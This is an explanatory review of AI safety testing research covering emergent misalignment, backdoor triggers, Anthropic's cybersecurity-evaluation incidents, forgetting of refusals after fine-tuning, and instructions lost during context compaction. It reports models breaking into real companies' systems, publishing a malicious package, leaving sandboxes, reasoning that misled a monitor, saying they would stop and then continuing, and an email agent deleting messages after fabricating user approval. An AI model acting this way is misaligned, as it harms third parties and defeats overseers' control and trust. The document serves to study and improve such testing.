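*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this effect, which the researchers discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on requests held back from training. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such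 as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology and a claim that AI should enslave humans.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance as teaching material. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, as well as their content. A developer who inspected only the code would find no difference between the two insecure-code data sets.

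Testing for refusals of harmful requests would not have revealed the problem either, because the insecure-code models usually still refused them. The models gave misaligned answers more often when they had to answer inside a piece of Python code, and some that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions gave misaligned answers in this format. Betley and colleagues could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the message. A clean result on a few ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe.

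### Three explanations of emergent misalignment

One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of a reckless or malicious character, and bad training examples strengthen it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Because only the description changed, differences in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) reflected who was supposed to be speaking. A small set of directions in the activations captured most of this difference in four unrelated subject areas.

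Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing those directions from its activations h at every step:

h′ = h − Σ_i (h · v_i) v_i

Removing the persona directions from the fine-tuned model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

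This is good evidence that the directions matter, because Nadaf changed them and observed the effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The evidence also comes from one fairly small model, and the teaching-material control did not work there as it had in GPT-4o. Copies trained on the teaching-material version of the code gave misaligned answers at least as often as copies trained on plain insecure code.

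Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from data and doesn't require a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. They grouped similar prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would be for single prompts. Still, a developer can measure the distance before fine-tuning and could use it to choose which prompts to test first.

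When Li and colleagues instead instructed ordinary models to act evil, they found no consistent relationship with distance. A direction associated with misalignment also did not always transfer between models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

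Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also favour an explanation based on training and data. The better a model had learned the narrow task, the more broadly misaligned it usually was. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the task without becoming broadly misaligned. They suggest that forgetting earlier safety training may also contribute.

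The persona and data accounts may both be partly right, since fine-tuning could strengthen a representation of a character that then affects some prompts more than others. But they imply different tests. If one persona drives all the behaviour, a tester could look for it with almost any question, but if closeness to the data matters, the questions have to resemble the fine-tuning examples. Until researchers settle this, it is safer to include both questions that resemble those examples and questions that don't.

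A third group of researchers doubts the measurements. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 60% to 80% of answers therefore scores 0.5, as does one that rises from 0% to 50%. Betley and colleagues' eight questions predicted the average change fairly well, but were poor at predicting which behaviours had changed. When two models had identical rates on those questions, their scores for the behaviour on which they differed most were typically 0.28 apart. Training on the insecure-code data set produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions on average, yet discrimination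 rose by 0.18.

The effect also varies greatly between models. Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1, which suggested that the effect grows with ability. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models they tested had the smallest average changes, 0.079 and 0.001. The model with the 0.001 change has an unusual design, and their fine-tuning method adjusted fewer parts of it, so the result may not mean that the model is safer. Developers have to test the model, data and training method they plan to use.

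### The cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In most of these experiments, researchers ask models questions, but a series of incidents in 2026 involved agents that acted for hours. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts also set no limits on where to search.

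In July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
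- An internal research model could not reach its target and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task. The command for abandoning it did not work, and the model then entered a third party's system.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had given the models false information, the models had kept to their assigned task, and the newest model had stopped without being told to. This view relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, where they often described the real internet as part of the exercise.

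By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and identified two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

### What the resampling experiments found

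The change came partly from resampling. The researchers cut a transcript at an important point, edited the evidence before it, ran the model again many times from there, and compared how often it took the same action:

effect of the edit = P(action | edited transcript) − P(action | original transcript)

At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, better evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way, which suggests that it did not act only because it mistook reality for a simulation. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of the runs with that statement it looked for a simulated way to publish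 instead.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output without the rest of the session, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly stated that the systems were real after about 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns followed it.

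The results for the internal research model were also less reassuring. When the researchers replayed the point where it had decided to stop, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the probability of stopping within 200 actions would be 1 − 0.945^20, or about 68%. But if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

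Opus 4.7 had a different problem. In its reasoning, it described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was an established business hardly changed how often the model accessed the company's systems (69% of runs before, 67% after). When a notice said access was not permitted, the model accessed them in 23% of runs, mostly reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut this to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of telling the model that access was not permitted.

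Resampling has limits because the edited transcripts already contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and because another model often supplied the responses of outside systems. Anthropic also built new simulations that ran from the beginning. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Another used ordinary software tasks that the model could not complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in.

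| Share of runs | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox in software tasks | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better, but rates of 31% and 33% are still high. An automated tester was trying to provoke harm, so these rates don't estimate how often the models would cause it in ordinary use. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

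Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning misled it into judging that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, by contrast, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had mentioned it. Using one monitor that sees only the actions and another that also sees the reasoning would therefore catch more than using either alone. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

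### Whether this was a failure to generalise

This case closely resembles CoinRun. In a properly sealed exercise, an agent that respects other people's systems and one that will do anything to find the flag can earn the same reward, because there are no outside systems to harm. Internet access reveals which goal an agent has learned, much as moving the coin did. The models' skills carried over to the real internet without appropriate limits on their use.

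Anthropic's study of its training gives this some support. Many training environments are simulations, so models were usually right to conclude during training that "this isn't real", and the company suspects that they became too ready to do so. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some deliberately impossible tasks, in which it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version without that training, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake.

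However, Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier tests, and biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes. To that extent the models generalised consistently, and behaviour that had been harmless in simulations caused damage in the real world. The prompts were also at fault. They included false information and instructions to attack, and did not specify which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7's response to a clear prohibition suggests that a better prompt might have prevented its attack.

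The July interpretation correctly explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence changed. Goal misgeneralisation plausibly describes that model's behaviour, but it has not been established as the cause, since Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning. Both interpretations are Anthropic's own, and the company has agreed to give METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

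### Building the tests

Anthropic says it did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Running more of the usual tests would probably not have helped. The July review found six runs with incidents among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so 1,000 runs from the same mix would have had about a 4% chance of including an incident. In the replication, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in four runs out of five.

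To test whether an agent has learned the intended goal, testers can list other goals that would have earned the same reward in training. For an agent that tidies inboxes, these might include reducing the number of messages, finishing quickly and getting the user's approval. Testers then create cases where these goals conflict with the intended one, such as an inbox in which every message is important, and record what the agent does.

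Testers should vary the cues about whether a situation is real independently of the cues about what is permitted. A simple design uses four versions of the same task, in which the setting appears either real or simulated and the use of outside systems is either clearly forbidden or not mentioned. Comparing the agent's behaviour across the versions shows what its restraint depends on. An agent that behaves well only when it judges the situation to be real is still a risk, because it can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Small differences between versions take many runs to detect. A tester needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate of violations from a 20% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

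Some tasks should have no permitted solution but give the agent a working way to stop, and the score should count stopping and reporting the problem as success. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript with a clear option to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took that option within four turns of losing its target. These tests should run in a sealed environment with live monitoring. For tests that measure ability, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead advises outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look elsewhere when it isn't. It also recommends stating limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of as facts ("you have no internet access"), which may turn out to be false.

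Testers should also compare what a model says in a chat with what it does as an agent. Anthropic interrupted the internal research model's transcript to ask the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The answers alone would have reassured a tester, so testers should present the same choice both as a chat question and early in an agent's task. They should present it again after many steps, because the reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within three turns.

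Tests of a fine-tuned model should cover subjects both close to and far from its new training data, and should use both the format of that data and ordinary conversation. Domingues and colleagues compared each model trained on bad answers with its original version and, for 12 of the 13 data sets, with a copy fine-tuned on the same prompts but with good answers. If only the model trained on bad answers gets worse, the content of those answers probably caused the decline. If both fine-tuned models get worse, the fine-tuning itself may have damaged something the original model had learned.

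## Testing what a model forgets when it is retrained

Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning, because old and new tasks use the same weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after training a small neural network on addition problems involving the number one and then on problems involving the number two. As the network learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to solve the first. Children don't forget how to add one when they learn to add two, so the result raised doubts about such networks as models of human learning.

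A language model retrained on a new task may lose earlier learning, including its habit of refusing harmful requests, and tests of the new task would not reveal this loss.

### How new training overwrites old learning

A gradient gives the rate at which a loss rises as each weight increases. Training on a new task moves the weights a small step, of size η, against that task's gradient, g_new. If g_old is the gradient of the old task's loss and θ is the angle between the two gradients, then

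change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new) = −η · |g_old| · |g_new| · cos θ

A training step on the new task also improves the old task if the angle between the two tasks' gradients is below 90°, but makes the old task worse if the angle is above 90°. This angle is not measured in ordinary fine-tuning, because the old data are no longer part of the training.

A model with a single weight w gives a simple example of forgetting. Its loss on the old task is 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and its loss on the new task is (w − 3)²/2, which is lowest at w = 3. When training on the new task begins, w is 1 and the gradient of the old loss is zero, so the first small step barely raises the old loss. At w = 2, the gradient is 4 for the old loss and −1 for the new one. Because these have opposite signs, each further step towards 3 raises the old loss. Training on the new task alone ends at w = 3,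 where the old loss is 8.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

minimise over w: L_new(w) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's importance, measured by its Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the old answers. A large F_i means that a small change to the weight would alter those answers a lot.

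In the example, we can set the importance to 4, the curvature of the old loss. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2(w − 1)². The total loss is lowest where (w − 3) + 4(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 1.4.

| Training | w | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Then new task alone | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Then new task with penalty | 1.4 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

Replay mixes examples of the old task into the new training. In this example it would also give w = 1.4, because the penalty happens to equal the old loss. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values. The penalty also treats each weight separately, although weights often matter in combination. Replay measures the old loss directly, but only on saved examples.

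Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared these methods with safety as the old task. They trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems or programming tasks. They also tried gradient projection, which calculates g_old from stored safety examples. Whenever the angle exceeds 90°, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient:

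g′ = g_new − (g_new · g_old / |g_old|²) · g_old

The table shows how often the model then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and how well it did the new task.

| Method | Unsafe answers after maths | Maths solved | Unsafe answers after code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
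| Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Replay needed only 250 safety examples for the mathematics run, one for every twenty new ones. EWC did much worse, but it had no safety examples during fine-tuning. In a harder version of the mathematics run, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests, an effect this table doesn't show. The model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

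### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this weakness widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though by less. These data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

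The loss can happen quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on 100 Alpaca examples, which took about 25 training steps. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

The rate was only 2.4% with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. But even with LoRA, it reached 44.8% when 5,000 examples were used.

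The angle between gradients explains only part of the damage to safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and it still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples. This is possibly because they measured the angles before fine-tuning, and the angles change as the weights change.

How much safety training a model forgets also depends on the size of the gradients that the new training examples produce. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a model on different fifths of the Dolly data, grouped by gradient size. Attacks on the original model succeeded 2.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% after training on those with medium-sized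 ones. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, whereas the model usually gives long ones. A reviewer checking for harmful content would find nothing wrong with them.

Developers also cannot reliably predict from the subject of the data how much retraining will weaken a model's safety. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four models on up to five subjects each and found that 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. Training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points and another's by 0.3. Training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 points, yet the same collection of mathematics problems did the most damage in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues. This may be because Alssum and colleagues had added safety training to a base model themselves, while Seth and colleagues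 started with finished models from large developers.

### Whether the model has forgotten what is harmful

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that starts answering requests it used to refuse has forgotten which requests are harmful. For each of eight chat models, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations and predicts whether a request is harmful. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of the models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen by at least ten percentage points.

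At the end of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At a later position, just before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two groups, while the others kept 87%. The activations had moved furthest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

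So the models still represented harmfulness, but this representation led to refusal less often. This is consistent with how easily Guo and colleagues repaired their models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe answers, ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. In one model with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

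It is less certain where in the network the change occurs. Guo and colleagues copied activations from the safe model into the final layer of the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But a model computes its first word directly from that layer, so copying the activations would remove almost any difference between two models, wherever it arose. Cao and colleagues could already see the change halfway through the network in five of their eight models.

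A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. On requests from sources the probes had not seen, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request, so the distinction was partly lost. Still, "forgetting" describes the change in behaviour better than the change inside the model. Someone who took the word literally might try to reteach the model what is harmful, when the main task is to restore its refusals.

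### What a before-and-after test must contain

The tester should give the old and new versions the same requests under the same settings and compare them answer by answer, because averages can hide losses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. It lost 3.56% of the answers and gained 3.61%, so average accuracy barely changed. On 1,000 safety requests, the same pattern would mean about 36 new failures. A better measure is

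retention = answers right both before and after / answers right before

If a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any retraining.

The test should use more than one set of harmful requests. Seth and colleagues tested a medical model that refused 79.5% of the requests in one public collection and 22.1% in another, so the report should give the result for each set as well as the average. The test should also include requests specific to the model's job. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of its answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to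 zero. The earlier refusal rate matters because it shows that the original model was already unsafe for this job.

Other parts of the test should cover:

- harmless requests that look dangerous, since a repaired model may refuse too much;
- abilities that were in neither the new training data nor any replayed data;
- questions on unrelated subjects, to catch emergent misalignment;
- the new task itself, because a model can keep its old abilities simply by learning nothing.

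The last item can also reveal bad training settings. In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, a very small step size raised accuracy on the new task by 12 points and kept 97% of the previously correct answers on other tasks. A step size 100 times larger kept only 33% of them and made the model slightly worse at the new task.

The random seed affects the results, as it did for the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, so the tester must test the exact weights that will go into service. Cao and colleagues did each fine-tuning run with three seeds, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered differed by up to 26 percentage points. They also suggest reporting the results of the old model's probe alongside the refusal rate. This requires access to the activations, which customers of a closed model usually don't have.

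### Forgetting in large models

Some researchers think catastrophic forgetting is largely a problem of small networks. Lampinen pointed out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026) that developers train large language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous ones. Lampinen argues that scale and pre-training have greatly reduced the interference between tasks, though not eliminated it. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks tend to be closer to perpendicular, so a training step on one task has less effect on the others.

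Adding a second weight to the earlier example shows why a larger network can forget less. The old loss is now 2(a − 1)² and the new loss is (a + b − 3)²/2, with training starting at a = 1 and b = 0. Ordinary training on the new task changes both weights equally and ends at a = 2 and b = 1, where the old loss is 2. But both losses are zero at a = 1 and b = 2, and EWC finds this solution because it penalises changes to a but not to b. A larger network has more such solutions, although ordinary training may still not find them.

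By contrast, *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that forgetting is as inevitable in modern models as it was in the small networks of the 1980s, and that some evidence suggests it may be worse in larger models.

The safety experiments don't fully support either view. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen3 model with the same LoRA method. The versions with weakened refusals answered 23–34% of harmful requests at 8 billion weights, 13–36% at 14 billion and 13–22% at 32 billion. The largest model lost less than the smallest, but before fine-tuning it had answered only 2.1%. The training method can make a bigger difference than model size. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all of the Llama model's weights on 5,000 examples, its general knowledge score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score fell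 only to 65.3%.

Lampinen's argument is convincing for broad abilities when developers choose the data and settings carefully. It is weaker for safety behaviour, which models learn late and from far less data, and which a customer's fine-tuning may not preserve. Lampinen also notes that lost abilities are often easy to recover. The safety results support this, but someone has to notice the loss first. The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, so we can't tell from them how much of their safety behaviour the leading models would lose.

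### Frozen weights and models that edit themselves

Most deployed models have fixed weights, so they can't forget anything through use, but they can't learn from their mistakes either. Stored notes, like the rule that Summer Yue's agent wrote for itself, only partly make up for this. Fixed weights do help with safety, because test results still apply to the model in use. In January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning after release, Transformer reported.

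Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without forgetting what was learned before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it might be less difficult than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was more sceptical. He told the publication Transformer that a much-praised Google method probably just made models "forget a little bit less".

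Published research had not confirmed Douglas's prediction by late November 2026, although AI companies may have results they haven't released. In May, Lampinen still considered it an open question whether existing techniques, such as written notes and training on past sessions, would be enough when combined. In October, Cho and colleagues found that a model could protect its old abilities by generating its own replay examples. But when these replaced 59 of 256 new examples, the improvement on the new task fell from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

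In November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights the ability to edit those weights and run programs, and showed it its marked answers to mathematics problems. The model wrote small edits and tested them on practice problems, without gradient-based training. It submitted its edits in three of eight sessions and withdrew them in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

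This is an improvement but not yet continual learning, because each session started from the original weights and the edits did not build on one another. The best edit increased one kind of setting by the same amount throughout the network. This helped the model finish more answers before reaching the length limit, but did not add new mathematical knowledge.

Such edits may be easier to inspect than ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that act in an environment, describes each update as an explicit edit that people can read, test and undo. But a readable edit can still have unexpected effects. Raising one setting throughout a network could improve its mathematics scores but also change how often it refuses harmful requests, which those scores would not reveal. Each accepted edit therefore needs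 the same before-and-after test as any other retraining, and a session can take as little as a few hours on a single chip.

The model should not decide alone whether to keep an edit. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, a version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and the model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

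## Testing whether instructions survive a long session

An instruction given during a session exists only in the context window, so a model can lose it even though its weights never change. The instruction can fade, which means it stays in the context but affects the model's behaviour less as the surrounding text grows. It can also be deleted during compaction, when a summary replaces earlier text and leaves the instruction out. Both failures look the same from outside. For example, an agent told to ask before acting stops asking. Testers need to know which failure is happening because a larger context window may prevent deletion but make fading worse.

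### How compaction deletes an instruction

An agent's software sends the model the whole conversation every time it needs a response. In Pi, an open-source coding agent, this includes a standing system message, descriptions of the tools, loaded files, and every message and tool result so far (Earendil, *How Compaction Works in Pi*, 2026). The conversation grows with each turn. Once it exceeds the context window, the request fails, and the software must either start an empty conversation or shorten the old one.

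In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted sessions of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 75,000 English words. The compacted versions were on average 182 times shorter than the originals.

*KVMem* (2026) gives a simple argument for why such a summary can never be completely safe. Let C be the compaction method and H₁ and H₂ two different sessions. Because C discards information, some pairs of sessions have the same summary:

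C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose the user said "ask before deleting" in history H₁ but not in H₂. If the two summaries are identical, the agent's later actions cannot depend on whether the user said it. To preserve the instruction reliably, the summariser would have to predict which details will matter, and an instruction about deleting may seem unimportant until there is something to delete.

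### Instructions that fade

An agent can break a rule even when the rule hasn't been deleted from its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models debug a fictional web application. Early in the session, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report to which all eight rules applied.

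Mistral Large 3 followed the instruction not to use bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Failures increased with the amount of text in the context, but the number of turns had no clear separate effect. Three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed data broke prohibitions more often than requirements. The fourth, Google's Gemma 4 31B, rarely broke any rule.

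These sessions never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, so instructions can begin to fade long before a modern context window is full. But the rules concerned only formatting, and nobody has shown that a ban on deleting files fades at the same rate. The difference between prohibitions and requirements also matters for monitoring. An operator who checked each report only for the incident number would have found no violations, even though the agent broke another rule in most of the reports.

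*SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models gradually stop following an instruction given in the first turn of a conversation, even when it is the only one. When users added or replaced instructions at random points, performance dropped by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last.

A test by Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, suggests that models often remember the instructions they break. The researchers gave a model a rule, continued the conversation for several turns, and then split it into two copies. In one copy, they asked the next ordinary question and checked whether the answer followed the rule. In the other, they asked the model to state the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had broken. This resembles the behaviour of the fine-tuned models that still represented which requests were harmful but answered them anyway.

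Success rates for the seven models that Zhu and Yuan tested ranged from 62.4% to 100%, and the average hardly changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). Most of these failures therefore had little to do with the length of the conversation. But the result shows that asking an agent whether it remembers a rule is a poor test. Repeating an instruction and following it are separate abilities for a language model, although in people the first is usually taken as a sign of the second. The tester therefore has to check the behaviour.

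### Telling fading from deletion

A tester can separate the two causes by giving a model the same request after different versions of the earlier session. Wang and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They tested six rules, such as drafting emails but leaving the user to send them. The model had tools for actions such as sending emails and running commands, and received a request to which the rule being tested applied.

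| What the model received | Rule followed |
|---|---|
| Full session, without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full session, with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the session that contained the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

The first row is necessary because an agent sometimes does what a rule requires without having seen it. The model nearly always obeyed when the rule came right after a short summary, but it obeyed only 73.4% of the time when the rule was in a session of about 100,000 tokens. This gap of 26 percentage points is a rough measure of fading. Compaction then took away another 42 points, leaving the model only slightly more likely to comply than if it had never received the rule. As a share of the largest possible effect, what remained was

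(31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8) ≈ 6%

The estimate of fading is rough because the last condition changed both the length of the text and the position of the rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of deletion more cleanly by comparing the same summary with and without a company rule. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The model also never broke the rule when it had the full session, but that session had only 5,900 tokens, which is too short to show much fading.

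### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues also reconstructed the conditions of Summer Yue's incident. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to go through them all and suggest what to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the same prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

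Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). This is good evidence that losing the rule caused most of the deletions, but having the rule did not always prevent them. In one of the 13 failures after the reminder, the agent wrote something that resembled the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails.

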